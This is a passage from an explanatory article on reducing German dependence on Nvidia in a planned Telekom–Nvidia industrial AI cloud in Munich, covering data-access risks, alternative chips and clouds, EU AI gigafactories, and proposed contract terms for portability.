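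Selling a chip does not give Nvidia the data that the chip processes. If Telekom alone runs the servers in Munich, Nvidia has no data to hand over. Nvidia would have data if its engineers copied factory data to their own systems to look for a fault, or if a company uploaded its data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Hintze expects Nvidia to contribute engineers, so the project would need rules on copying data.

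Telekom is German but owns just over half of T-Mobile US, which could give American authorities a way to put pressure on it. In an opinion for the German interior ministry that became public in 2025, legal scholars at the University of Cologne concluded that US orders may apply even to European companies with significant business in the United States. The EU's Data Act, however, requires cloud providers to prevent foreign authorities from accessing non-personal data where this would break European or national law. Telekom could therefore face conflicting duties.

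Encryption protects stored files well if the factory keeps the key, but a GPU has to decrypt the data to train on it. Recent Nvidia chips can shield data even during training, though the customer has to trust Nvidia's own check that the chip is genuine and properly configured. For most machine data, the American legal risk is probably smaller than the risk of ordinary theft. That may not hold for a defence supplier or a company under investigation in the United States.

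### Other chips

AMD is the most realistic alternative for training. Stuttgart's supercomputing centre, which also serves industrial users, has run Hunter, an AMD-based supercomputer, since early 2025. Finnish researchers had already trained large language models on LUMI, another AMD-based supercomputer, in Finland. A ministry could therefore ask for an industrial model that works on both Nvidia and AMD chips without relying on experimental technology.

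Google and Amazon also design AI chips, which customers mostly rent through the companies' own clouds. All three rivals are American, so buying from them would put pressure on Nvidia's prices but would not protect Germany from US export controls. Buying from the Chinese company Huawei would avoid dependence on an American supplier, but the Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using some of Huawei's chips could break US export rules. Germany would also become dependent on a Chinese supplier, which few German ministries would accept.

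No European company sells a chip that could replace a B200 for training large models. The French company SiPearl has developed a general-purpose processor for the JUPITER supercomputer, but JUPITER's AI chips come from Nvidia. Europe has better prospects with chips that run a trained model inside a machine, and Glauner also recommends supporting these. The Dutch company Axelera AI sells such chips for analysing camera images. A factory could train an inspection model on Nvidia chips in Munich and run it on a European chip beside the conveyor.

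### Other clouds and the EU gigafactories

German companies can already rent GPUs from European providers, including Ionos and the Schwarz Group's Stackit in Germany, and OVHcloud and Scaleway in France. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, is building an €11 billion data centre in Lübbenau, south-east of Berlin, with room for up to 100,000 AI chips. It plans to finish the first stage by the end of 2027. These providers reduce dependence on American cloud companies, but they mostly use Nvidia chips for AI.

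Amazon opened a "sovereign" European cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026, with separate European companies and staff to run it. The parent company is still American, so the cloud offers weaker protection against US legal orders than a European-owned provider. Amazon also announced €16 billion of investment in Germany for 2027. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie doubts that much of this is additional, because the sum matches Amazon's recent spending trend.

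The EU's main response to the shortage of computing power is a plan for up to five AI gigafactories. The European Commission presented it in 2025 with a €20 billion fund, and had received 76 expressions of interest from 16 countries by June. When Telekom and Nvidia announced the Munich cloud that month, Langkamp described it as a step toward a gigafactory. In November 2026 gigafactories were still only planned and Telekom's chief executive was still objecting to the terms, so companies can't count on one for projects that start in 2027.

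Even a finished gigafactory would mainly change who runs the computers and where. At €25,000 per chip, the low price implied by Telekom's expansion, 100,000 chips would cost €2.5 billion. Most of that would go to Nvidia unless the operator chose another supplier. The EU could require each site to include a sizeable share of chips from other suppliers. That would make the centres harder to run, but it would give AMD and future European suppliers a customer large enough to justify improving their software.

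### Terms that would reduce dependence

The ministries can't make Germany independent of Nvidia's chips through a contract, but they can keep a later switch affordable. Five terms would help most:

- The developers publish each model's parameters in a common file format, with the training code and test results, and show that it runs on at least one other maker's chips.
- Simulated scenes and machine data use open standards, such as OpenUSD for scenes and OPC UA for communication between machines.
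- A company owns the changes it makes to a model with its own data, as far as the base licence allows, and may run the result with any operator.
- Nvidia's staff work on factory data only in systems that Telekom or the company controls, and Nvidia may not train its own products on that data without separate consent.
- If a partner leaves, it hands over everything needed to continue and supports the system for a fixed period, such as 12 months.

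Requiring tests on other chips from the start would be cheap. On the estimate above, it adds about €26,000 for a standard language model, while moving a finished robot system to other chips could cost more than ten times as much. The developers might have to give up some speed on Nvidia's chips to keep the code portable.

Subsidies could also preserve competition. According to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, the broadcaster Tagesschau reported that the government might help German users pay for computing time in the Telekom and Nvidia cloud. The group puts the cooperation at €300 million, although the ministries announced no amount. With vouchers valid at any suitable European provider, companies could buy the same kind of computing without the subsidy favouring one data centre.

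Neither the ministries nor Nvidia has announced any of the five terms as a contractual commitment. The closest is the stated aim of open industrial models. Early press reports said that companies would keep control of their data, but didn't explain how. Ownership of the models is also unsettled. The ministries can settle some of this without Nvidia by making publication, open formats and tests on other chips conditions of their first funding call.
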